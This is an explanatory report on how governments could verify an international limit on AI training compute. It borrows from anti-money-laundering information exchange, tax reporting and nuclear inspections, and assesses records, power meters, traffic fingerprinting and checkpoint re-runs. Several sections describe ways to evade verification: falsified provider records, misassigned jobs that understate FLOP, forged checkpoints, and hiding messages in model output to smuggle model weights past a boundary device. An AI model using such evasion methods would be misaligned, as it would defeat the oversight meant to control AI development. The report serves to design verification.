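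The system exists mainly to fight money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, a government office that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments, analyzes them and passes the useful ones to the police. These units exchange information through the Egmont Group, which has 186 members, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

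### How a bank's report reaches another country

Suppose a bank in Luxembourg notices that a small trading company has received €3 million and forwarded all of it the same day, with no sign of any trade.

1. The bank files a suspicious-transaction report with Luxembourg's unit, normally without telling the customer.
2. The unit compares the report with company registers, police files and other banks' reports. It can also ask the bank for more. It learns that the company's owner lives in Brazil.
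3. Brazil's unit, which is working on an embezzlement case, asks Luxembourg what it has on the owner. The request describes the case, explains the link with Luxembourg and states how Brazil will use the answer.
4. Luxembourg's unit replies over Egmont's encrypted network. If its own files aren't enough, it can question Luxembourg's banks on Brazil's behalf.
5. Brazil uses the reply only for the purpose it gave. To pass the file to another authority or use it for something else, it needs Luxembourg's consent.

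These rules come from the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which bind all members. The Principles encourage units to send at least a partial or negative reply within 30 business days (about six weeks). That is slower than the five days in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but much faster than formal legal assistance. Luxembourg can refuse Brazil's request if Brazil can't protect the information or doesn't answer Luxembourg's own requests, but bank secrecy alone isn't grounds for refusal.

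Under the consent rule, if Brazil's request named a prosecutor's office, Brazil may assume that Luxembourg agrees to share the file with that office unless Luxembourg explicitly refuses. Luxembourg should refuse only on limited grounds, such as harm to a criminal investigation or clearly disproportionate harm to the legitimate interests of a person, a company or the state. If the customer were a country's leading AI developer, the government might use that last exception to refuse.

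Requests also have to be specific. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a guide from the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC, tells financial intelligence units to avoid "fishing expeditions" and to ask abroad only when their own analysis suggests that the answer would help. This protects innocent customers, but a treaty verifier often has no suspect and wants to know whether anyone at a foreign provider has exceeded the limit. A financial intelligence unit would probably call such a request a fishing expedition.

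### Common standards, peer reviews and lists

Luxembourg can answer Brazil only if its banks have collected the information. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes the common standards. Its 40 recommendations cover identifying customers and their owners, keeping records, reporting suspicious transactions and cooperating with other countries. They aren't a treaty, so each government has to put them into its own law. More than 200 jurisdictions belong to FATF's global network, most through regional partner bodies.

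Governments review one another's systems. Experts from other countries read the laws, visit the country to interview officials and banks, and rate both the rules and how well they work. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the report, as they did for Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 (FATF, 2026).

FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix the weaknesses by agreed dates, while FATF monitors them more closely. FATF asks other countries to protect themselves against those on the "black list". At the end of October 2026, the black list contained Iran and North Korea, against which FATF calls for countermeasures, and Myanmar, for which it calls for extra checks on customers, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

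The grey list changes often. In June, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). In October, it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Countries want to leave the list because foreign banks may treat customers from listed countries as riskier, which can make payments slower and more expensive.

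FATF's reviewers assess a country's system as a whole and don't check every file. Reviewers of cloud companies could similarly test whether staff ask who owns a customer and whether the government follows up on reports, but they would probably miss a single account that the government had told a provider to leave out.

American banks' early record suggests that standards achieve little without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A scheme for compute should cost far less, because it would cover a small number of very large customers rather than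 everyone with a bank account.

### Automatic exchange of tax records

Tax authorities exchange records on every foreign customer, whether or not they suspect the customer of anything. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, a bank works out where each account holder is resident for tax. If the holder is resident in another participating country, each year the bank sends its own tax authority the holder's name, address, taxpayer number, balance and income. The tax authority forwards the record to the country where the holder is resident. If the account belongs to a shell company, the bank has to identify the people who control it.

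More than 100 jurisdictions take part. In 2023 they exchanged information on about 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion, by the OECD's count.

Automatic exchange seems to have reduced tax evasion considerably without ending it. The economists Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in 2020 that it had cut foreigners' deposits in offshore centers by about 11.5%. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. Households still held offshore wealth equal to about a tenth of world GDP, but only around a quarter of it escaped tax, compared with nearly all of it before. These estimates are rough because people try to hide this wealth. Some owners may also have moved their money into property, which the standard doesn't cover.

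Under a training limit, automatic exchange would reveal large customers that nobody had thought to ask about. It would also send foreign governments the records of every customer who had done nothing wrong, which would be a large part of China's and the United States' objection.

### A counterpart for AI computing

Egan and Heim envisage an intergovernmental organization for compute that would share information about risks and align countries' standards, much as FATF does for banks. Heim and colleagues propose a similar body. Neither paper details how countries would exchange customer records, but a treaty could combine automatic reports on the largest customers with Egmont-style requests for more information.

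Each country would have a compute unit, and every provider would send it a quarterly report on customers whose compute use exceeded a threshold. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of a tenth of that would be about 7 million H100-hours. The reports would need a common format. Most of the identity fields below are on Egan and Heim's list of what providers might collect.

| Field | What the unit would use it for |
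|---|---|
| Legal name and registration number | Finding the same company at another provider |
| Owners, with dates of birth and identity numbers | Connecting companies that have different names |
| Chip model and chip-hours for each month | Calculating how much training was possible |
| Data center | Comparing the total with the site's capacity |
| Stated purpose | Noticing use that doesn't fit it |
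| Any customers who rent the chips in turn | Finding the real user and avoiding double counting |

Egan and Heim propose that providers alert customers' account managers when computing use reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expect few customers to be near it, because most use either very little computing or far more. That might change under a cap, since developers would have a reason to finish just below it.

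The units would also need agreed grounds for requesting a full file. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs that the units could use, including unclear funding, an order for much more compute than today's leading models need, and activity that looks like training from a customer who said it would be serving users. Their list also includes directors with ties to a "country of concern" and large data flows to or from one. Those two signs suit American export controls, but China would hardly accept them as grounds for a request under a treaty with the United States.

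Limits on how governments use the records would be harder to agree on. Under Egmont's consent rule, the American unit would need Singapore's permission before giving a record from Singapore to the officials who enforce export controls. This rule wouldn't protect the Shenzhen-owned company in the earlier example, because its provider is under American jurisdiction. China wouldn't have a say, since it neither sent nor received the record. A treaty could give the customer's home country a right to object to uses other than verification, though it would have to stop that country from using the right to block verification.

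### Matching one customer across several providers

Suppose a developer rents 30 million H100-hours in Ireland, 25 million in Japan and 20 million in Brazil. At 40% utilization, those 75 million hours could perform about 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the cap. No single account could have exceeded the cap at that utilization, so if governments shared records only on request, none of the three would have much reason to ask about the accounts in the other two countries. Automatic reporting of accounts above 7 million hours would cover all three.

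Someone then has to add up the three reports. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, if that government shares some information with the United States. They hope this would ease disputes over privacy. Tax records already go to the customer's home country. If cloud records did too, the developer's home government in this example would receive all three reports and could calculate the total.

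A tax authority has a strong reason to use a report about an evader, because it is owed the money. Under a training limit, however, the home government may have wanted the run to happen, so Ireland, Japan and Brazil would also need to send their reports to the verifier.

Units that didn't want to disclose every large customer could use private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggest for comparing providers' records. Each unit would encrypt its list of owners, and a joint calculation would show which owners were on more than one list without revealing the others. A related technique, secure multi-party computation, could add up an owner's hours without revealing each unit's figures to the others. The units would exchange full files only if the total exceeded the cap. The Egmont guide already recommends that financial intelligence units consider such techniques.

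The calculation can't match an owner who appears under different names. Identity numbers would fix differences in spelling, but they wouldn't expose a developer who had paid three people to pose as owners. The units would have to investigate the companies those people claimed to own in the ordinary way, by looking at who paid the bills and who logged in.

Having governments match the records would probably avoid one legal problem. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competing cloud companies can tell each other about their customers. If the companies reported only to the units, Microsoft wouldn't have to learn what Amazon's customers were buying.

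Heim and colleagues are fairly optimistic that developers can't easily evade a threshold by splitting training among providers. They argue that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is slightly above what current models use, a developer would need more than ten providers to train the next generation without crossing it at any of them, and few providers have that much capacity. This argument is good for large jumps in computing, but a developer who wanted to exceed the cap by 8%, as in the example, could do so with two providers.

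### Chips as the reward for joining

A country that joined would have to spend money and would perhaps lose some customers, so Heim and colleagues discuss rewarding countries that adopt the oversight rules by letting only them buy the most advanced AI chips. They compare this to the way unimpeded access to the American banking system depends on a country's compliance with FATF standards. Egan and Heim also consider withholding chips, but they would begin with diplomacy, particularly with Japan and with European countries, which they estimate host about a quarter of the world's data centers.

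The offer would be most persuasive to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which want large numbers of American chips and can't make their own. The November 2026 export rule already attaches conditions to chips for some of these countries, but the United States sets the terms alone and receives the information. A club could give its members a say in the rules and access to other members' records.

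China is a harder case because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to it since 2022, and so has already carried out much of the threat. The United States could instead offer to relax the restrictions, but American officials would worry that China might take the chips and then leave the agreement. They would probably prefer to offer rented computing because they could cut it off, but that would also make it less attractive to China.

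Heim and colleagues acknowledge other risks. The club could hurt American chipmakers, and it would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in advanced chips. Countries that build up their own computing capacity may also lose interest in common rules. Rewarding countries with chips for filing complete reports might weaken the evidence, since it gives them a reason to make incomplete reports look complete.

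### Russia's suspension and America's absence

FATF first restricted Russia in June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine. It ended Russia's leadership and advisory roles, its part in decisions on standards and its right to provide experts for peer reviews, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*. In February 2023 FATF suspended Russia's membership, which ended its access to meetings and documents, according to Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war*. Russia still has to follow the standards and meet its financial obligations, and it kept its rights in FATF's regional partner for Eurasia (FATF, 2024).

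In October 2023 the Egmont Group suspended Russia's financial intelligence unit, Rosfinmonitoring, and cut off the exchange of information with it. According to the Egmont Group (2023), the unit's position on its government's actions had "severely eroded" trust. Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine* (2023) reports that Rosfinmonitoring lost access to the group's secure network. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, cited five people who had dealt with the unit and reported that it was nominally independent but acted as an arm of the FSB, Russia's security service.

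Russia's ambassador in Washington argued that the United States would suffer too, because Rosfinmonitoring would have to pause some of its international work (Russian Embassy in Washington, *Ambassador Anatoly Antonov's answer to a media question*, 2023). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument seems partly right, because other countries can no longer use Egmont's network to ask Rosfinmonitoring about a Russian account.

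Ukraine has also tried to have FATF blacklist Russia. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected the proposal in October 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by AML Intelligence (2024). Russia's status was unchanged after FATF's October 2026 meeting. In November, Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, said Russia had been nominated for FATF's lists 14 times and was preparing for a FATF review in 2028, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026).

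A compute body that suspended a suspected violator could likewise lose that country's records when it most needed them. It would do better to keep requiring reports and withdraw benefits, such as new chips or access to other members' records. Even then, a country with powerful allies might escape any penalty that required their agreement. China might also worry about losing its membership over an unrelated dispute, since FATF and Egmont acted largely because of a war.

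The United States has weakened automatic tax exchange by not taking part in the Common Reporting Standard. Its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, makes foreign banks report Americans' accounts. The United States sends some information in return, but generally not account balances or the names of the people behind shell companies. Casi, Spengel and Stage found signs that the United States was becoming an attractive place to hide money as other countries began exchanging records.

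A country with plenty of chips could attract developers in the same way if it stayed outside a system for exchanging compute records. The gap would probably be worse than in banking, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China. Unless both countries joined, the system would miss many of the largest training runs.

### Which violations the model could catch

Money launderers are usually private criminals, so governments such as Brazil's and Luxembourg's would both want to catch an embezzler. A training limit would produce some similar cases. If a private developer hid a training run from its own government by renting computing power through shell companies in three other countries, all four governments would have a reason to cooperate, and matching their records might well expose the run.

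Other governments might prefer not to examine the records. Heim and colleagues warn that some countries could use weak rules to attract AI companies, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. Peer reviews and conditions on access to chips suit this problem fairly well, because a small host country probably wants the chips more than any one customer.

The model could also help if a government secretly supported a developer that rented chips abroad. China's unit might ignore a report about a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia, but Malaysia's unit would have its own copy and less reason to hide it. Avellar and Grunewald note that tracking chips after a foreign company buys them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A network of compute units could provide some of that cooperation.

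The financial intelligence model works worst when a government knows about a prohibited training run in its own country. The provider would report to a unit which that government controls, no foreign unit would have a copy of the report, and requesting the file would reveal to the government what the verifier suspected. The United States and China would worry most about runs like this, so the verifier would need ways to test a provider's records without relying on the government that sends them.

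## Testing whether the records are genuine

A provider that wants to deceive a foreign verifier has to do more than change one number, because other documents, machines and people may contradict it. Governments have done little to look for such contradictions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that American, European and British policies had all relied on training figures that developers reported, with no independent technical way to check them.

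Suppose a developer, like the company in Singapore, rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days and must declare training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. To help the developer hide the run, the provider records a rental of only 2,000 chips, which would put the developer safely below the threshold.

| | Actual rental | False record |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Chip-hours | 43.2 million | 4.32 million |
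| Possible training at 40% utilization | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Bill at $2 per chip-hour | $86.4 million | $8.6 million |
| Electricity at 1.25 kilowatts per chip | 54 GWh | 5.4 GWh |

### Whether the paperwork agrees

The easiest check is to compare the provider's contracts, invoices, allocation logs, tax filings and chip inventory with one another. The developer presumably still pays the full $86.4 million, so the provider has to book the other $77.8 million as income from somebody else or receive it in secret. It also has to explain how the remaining 18,000 chips were used. It has probably claimed their cost against tax, so it can't easily pretend they don't exist. It could log them as idle, but at $30,000 a chip, it would be claiming that it left $540 million of equipment unused for three months.

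Baker and colleagues suggest testing whether the records are plausible. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. They also suggest financial audits, and expect whistleblower programs to make documents harder to forge. But they consider both tests supplementary, because a determined state could get around them.

Documents that agree with each other prove little if the same people wrote them all. The German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020, had listed €1.9 billion as cash in Asian bank accounts, but the money probably didn't exist. For years, its auditor had accepted documents from a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank. A verifier should check records directly with the other party to a transaction, such as the customer, the bank or the company that sold the chips.

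This check therefore requires the verifier to trust that at least one of those parties is outside the conspiracy. If the provider, developer, bank and tax office all answer to the host government, the most useful outsider may be a foreign chipmaker. Nvidia's shipping records could show that the provider received 20,000 chips, though not what it did with them. For chips that Huawei made and sold within China, the verifier would have no foreign seller to ask.

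### Comparing two governments' figures

When a customer rents chips abroad, both governments could report the rental, as they do for chemical shipments under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The figures for chemicals often disagree, usually for innocent reasons. One country may count a shipment when it reaches a free port, and the other only when it clears customs. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January can be counted in different years. Governments may also treat dilute mixtures differently, or fail to collect figures from small traders. In 2008 the convention's members agreed on guidelines for what counts as an import or export, but mismatches have continued.

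Governments' figures for trade in computing would probably differ at least as often as their figures for goods at first. A Japanese company might rent chips in Malaysia through an Irish subsidiary, and the three governments could reasonably disagree about which country had imported the service. Resellers would add to the confusion. Chip-hours also don't pass through customs, so the buyer's government would know only what its companies reported or what it could infer from their payments.

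A large enough mismatch would still be informative. If Malaysia reported 4.32 million chip-hours for the developer and Japan reported 43.2 million, differences in accounting dates could hardly explain the tenfold gap. But if the developer had given Japan the same false figure, the two reports would match. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if the provider and customer didn't coordinate their reports, or if one of the governments checked for itself. The comparison also requires two governments, so it can't be made when the provider and customer are in the same country.

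### What a daily fingerprint can prove

Cryptographic commitments stop a provider from rewriting a customer's file unnoticed, and they cost very little. Standard software can turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. With a secure method, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The provider sends the verifier a fingerprint every evening and keeps the file.

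Here is how an honest provider's first three days might look, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

| Day | Chips recorded for the developer | Fingerprint deposited |
|---|---:|---|
| Monday | 20,000 | 4f9a |
| Tuesday | 20,000 | b027 |
| Wednesday | 20,000 | 91d3 |

Two months later, the provider hears that inspectors are coming and changes Tuesday's figure to 2,000. The edited file produces the fingerprint e61c, but the verifier has b027. If each day's file has to include the previous day's fingerprint, the provider can't delete Tuesday's file unnoticed either.

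If the provider had written 2,000 on Tuesday evening, however, it would have deposited e61c at the time, and the false file would always match its fingerprint. A commitment records what the provider claimed on a given day, whether or not the claim was true. It is useful mainly because a provider that lies must choose its lie before it knows what a power meter, a whistleblower or the developer's own announcement might reveal, and must then keep to that lie for 90 days.

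Fingerprints can also reveal information if the original entry is easy to guess. Suppose the verifier knows that an entry contains one of 1,000 company names and a whole number of chip-hours up to 100 million, which makes 100 billion possible entries. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a Bitcoin-mining chip can calculate 200 trillion fingerprints a second, so a similar chip could try every possible entry in half a millisecond. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before taking its fingerprint, and to disclose that number only if the verifier asks to see the entry.

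### How many records to check

Once the provider has committed to its records, the verifier can pick some at random and examine them closely. Suppose 3% of the records are false and a close examination always exposes a false one. The chance that 100 random picks include no false records is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a close examination exposes a false record only half the time, each pick has a 1.5% chance of exposing one, and the overall chance falls to about 78%.

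The 78% figure assumes that each examination succeeds or fails independently. That assumption is probably wrong for forgery, because a provider that can produce one convincing contract can produce a hundred. If there is a 50% chance that the provider has found a way to beat the examination every time, the verifier's overall chance of catching it can't rise above 50%, however many records the verifier examines.

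Cankaya does the same calculation in reverse. If 100 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 2.95% of the records are false. With 1,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.3%, and with 10,000 it falls to 0.03%. The number of checks needed for a given level of assurance doesn't grow with the number of records, so checking a very large provider needn't take much more work than checking a small one.

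But even 0.3% may be too much, because one false customer file might be enough to hide a training run, and a random sample could easily miss it.

The verifier would do better to sample chips and hours instead of customers. It might ask the provider to show what the chip with a certain serial number was doing at 3 a.m. on February 9. If the site has 100,000 chips, the 18,000 with false records account for 18% of its chip-hours, and 16 random picks have a better than 95% chance of including at least one false record. If a more patient developer set aside 0.8% of a fleet for a whole year, the verifier would need about 373 picks for a 95% chance. The verifier would still need some way to tell that the record was false.

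A host state might suspect the verifier of choosing the most commercially sensitive files and calling the choice random. To prevent this, each side can deposit the fingerprint of a secret number. Both sides then reveal their numbers and combine them to select a file, so neither can steer the choice after seeing the other's number.

A sample drawn from the provider's customer list cannot include a customer the provider never recorded. Sampling chips by serial number avoids this problem only if the chips are on the inventory, so the verifier needs a chip count from inspectors or the manufacturer.

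### Power meters

The provider in the example might have recorded its 18,000 extra chips as idle. A power meter would probably expose that, because the chips and their share of the other equipment would draw about 22.5 megawatts when working and far less when idle. But if the provider had assigned the chips to an invented customer running a chatbot, the site's total power use could look normal.

Baker and colleagues propose power meters on the equipment that supplies each server or group of servers. Inspectors would read the meters on site, accompanied by the provider's staff. Both sides could take apart randomly chosen meters to look for hidden functions, and seals and cameras would help expose tampering. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every AI chip in the world's data centers, which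 would mean making and installing millions.

Electricity use is easier to measure than to convert into FLOP. The verifier has to multiply the energy used by the operations the chips perform per unit of energy. That ratio depends on the type of work, number format, temperature and cooling. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. In a million-chip fleet, an error of that size could hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the verifier would have to correct for it.

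An operator could also exploit the conversion more deliberately. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. For the same power reading, the first could have performed 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The operator could claim that each server ran its less productive job, for a total of 200 operations, when the servers really performed 400. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only claims in which the operator has assigned jobs to servers reasonably efficiently.

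Ansari considers power monitoring ready to detect large-scale computing, but not to identify AI training without other evidence. As of April 2026, no published study had measured the method's false alarm rate. Researchers have since worked on finer measurements, in papers such as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips. Some of these include training episodes hidden in work declared as serving, which a treaty verifier would need to detect.

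### Recording network traffic

Chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so devices that copy this traffic could reveal much more than a power meter. Baker and colleagues calculate that one device on a connection between servers could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, and that one on a connection between individual chips could fill it much faster. The devices would therefore have to store random samples of the traffic. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

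Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues avoid some of this by monitoring only what enters and leaves the data center. In their design, which they presented in 2026:

1. All traffic passes through a device at the data center's boundary. It overwrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal and evens out the timing.
2. The device takes a fingerprint of each batch of traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the provider an identical copy, so it can make sure that nothing else is leaving.
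3. The provider stores the original traffic.
4. The verifier later picks some fingerprints. The provider takes the matching traffic to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it gets the same output.

Neither side has to trust a processor the other made. Each can check the other's equipment using its own copy of the light passing through the glass.

For a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips serving a chatbot at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the provider would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. The verifier would need up to 200 petabytes to store the fingerprints. Grouping and compressing the data could reduce both storage requirements by several orders of magnitude.

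Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

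Some information could still leak out. AI output is partly random, so an operator could hide messages in it. Even if the verifier repeated the work to check the output, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through. With 200,000 chips working at full speed, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about one kilobit a day.

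The device aims to stop the results of training from leaving the building unnoticed, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a model inside, which is a more basic problem for a training limit. Somebody could still carry the model out on a disk, so the design depends on guards or cameras that both sides trust. It also depends on the building having no other cable or radio link to the outside.

### Re-running part of the work

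The provider could try to explain the 18,000 chips by inventing several smaller, permitted training runs. The verifier could then ask for evidence that the runs took place. Developers normally save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Baker and colleagues suggest picking two neighboring checkpoints at random and repeating the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data. The result should closely match the later checkpoint. If a run has 1,000 such intervals, repeating ten of them takes only about 1% of the original computing.

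A re-run can also show how much computing the work needs. But Baker and colleagues describe several ways a developer could fake the evidence. It could join pieces of unrelated runs, submit a "training" program that only copies finished numbers out of a data file, or pad the program with calculations the developer never performed.

To make forgery harder, the developer could be required to start from random numbers and use the training examples in a random order, so that it couldn't choose either to suit a forgery. The verifier could also check whether each checkpoint performs better on the examples it was most recently trained on, as real checkpoints tend to. Researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments. Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own examples as training proceeds, so the defenses may be weakest for an increasingly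 important kind of training.

Re-running a genuine computation can produce slightly different numbers, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order. A forger could hide small changes within whatever difference the verifier tolerates. In experiments, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found the differences small enough to verify both training and the use of finished models. For finished models, using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Longer re-runs increased the differences.

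It may be possible to remove the differences altogether. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced language models' outputs exactly by imitating several types of Nvidia chip in software. This requires detailed records of how the original job ran, such as how many requests the chips processed together. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers to get identical results on different kinds of processor. An image model run this way matched the ordinary version's output in all 65,536 pixels. However, the paper compares the method's speed only with a basic version of its own, so it is unclear how much slower the method is than normal, optimized software.

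Both exact methods apply to using a finished model, but verifying a training limit requires equally exact methods for training. One reader of Cankaya's system overview objected that every component of a training job would have to behave predictably at once, and that enforcing this could make monitored data centers so slow that developers avoided them. Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal for finished models, but agreed that training is different and suggested leaving it until later.

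The re-runs need a facility that neither side can secretly control. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier provides and operates the computers, while the host state guards the building and limits what information leaves. Cankaya would add a third party's computers to those of the two sides and release a result only if all three agreed.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a similar facility, a data center that both sides have verified, along with simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers under inspection. They conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-center computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. That is fairly encouraging, because they make assumptions that would make verification harder, namely that developers can split training across many small sites, that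 training methods improve quickly, and that the rules may have to cover secret military work.

If the equipment regularly reports mismatches that turn out to be software bugs, the verifier may start to ignore them and could then miss real cheating. Cankaya suggests measuring the normal error rate before the system goes into use and agreeing in advance how to investigate mismatches, but leaves others to design the investigation procedure.

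### Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs

A chip with confidential computing can sign a statement about the code it ran, so the developer's chips could in principle report how many FLOP they performed. The verifier would then have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, which would be awkward for China if they were Nvidia's and for the United States if they were Huawei's.

The verifier would also have to trust that nobody had broken the chip's security. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers often can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Until confidential computing can protect whole clusters, Ansari expects it to be more useful for small checks on single chips than for certifying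 a full training run.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. It relies on mathematics instead of the chip. Proving the sum of customers' chip-hours this way should take fairly little computation.

Proving what an AI model computed takes far more computation. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving only a random sample of requests reduces the work. For a fleet of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day, Cankaya calculates that 100 extra chips could produce about 11,000 proofs daily. If none showed a problem, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. This method covers only the use of finished models, and it can't sample a request that the provider never recorded.

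### How far a foreign verifier could trust each record

The list below ranks the evidence from least to most trustworthy, assuming that the host government may be helping the provider. The order is a judgment, and particular cases could differ. For example, an invoice to a hostile foreign customer might be better evidence than a signed report from a chip with a known flaw.

The records near the top identify customers, while the measurements near the bottom mostly show what machines did. A verifier trying to find out who carried out a forbidden run would therefore still need the records near the top, even though they are weaker evidence. These weaker records are also the ones available now. Ansari found that the technical methods a treaty would need most, such as reliable proof of how a model was trained, were among the least developed.

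| Evidence | How it could still be false |
|---|---|
| Customer's description of its work | The customer lies |
| Ownership documents | The customer uses front companies, or officials accept false papers |
| Provider's usage logs | The provider invents or edits entries |
| Invoices that match payments and tax filings | The provider and customer collude, with help from the bank or tax office |
| The same records with daily fingerprints | The provider and its helpers lie from the first day |
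| Totals that another government confirms | Both governments receive the same lie, or they collude |
| Reports signed by the AI chips | The chipmaker cheats, or somebody breaks the chip's security |
| Declared work re-run in a joint facility | The developer supplies convincing forged checkpoints, code or data |
| Readings from meters and network devices that both sides control | Somebody bypasses the devices or tampers with them unnoticed |

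## When a host government falsifies or withholds records

Suppose meters show 20,000 chips running in a data center where the provider's records show 2,000. The provider may have deceived its own government as well as the verifier, or it may have been following the government's orders. The government may also refuse to hand over any records. The verifier has to tell these situations apart because a government that was deceived can be the verifier's best source of help, while one that ordered the deception will obstruct the investigation.

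### Who is deceiving whom

A provider acting alone can't control its country's banks, tax office or electricity company, so its false records will usually contradict theirs. Once the verifier points out a contradiction, an honest government has good reason to investigate, and it can search offices and question staff in ways that foreigners can't. It would probably produce original documents and an explanation that outsiders could check, and it might make an arrest.

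If the government ordered the deception, it can make the domestic documents agree with each other. To find contradictions, inspectors then need evidence it doesn't control, such as a foreign chipmaker's sales figures, satellite images, their own measurements or testimony from an employee who has left the country. The government's behavior can also reveal the deception. Iraq and Syria both tended to deny everything, then admit roughly what inspectors could already prove.

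A refusal to provide records is obvious immediately but hard to interpret. The state might be hiding a forbidden training run, or it might be protecting a military customer whose training is well within the limit. A state that listed its sensitive sites when it joined the treaty is more believable than one that declares a site secret only after inspectors ask about it.

### North Korea's plutonium

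On May 4, 1992, North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first list of nuclear material. The country declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb, and said its technicians had separated it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how the inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where workers had handled fresh plutonium. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium indicates how long ago the plutonium was purified. The wipes pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The traces of plutonium in the waste also differed in composition from the declared plutonium, although both should have come from the same fuel.

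North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged the fuel's history. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the sealed boxes.

The other independent evidence came from American satellites. In September 1992, North Korea let two IAEA officials visit a building near the plutonium plant, where they saw a single storey containing military equipment. Satellite photographs taken during construction showed a lower storey, which had since been buried. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, explained to the Security Council why the lower storey mattered (IAEA 1993). A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide.

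For AI training, the equivalent of the nuclear waste is probably electricity use, but someone must measure it during the training run. Timing also mattered for the satellite photographs, which were taken before North Korea covered the building's lower storey.

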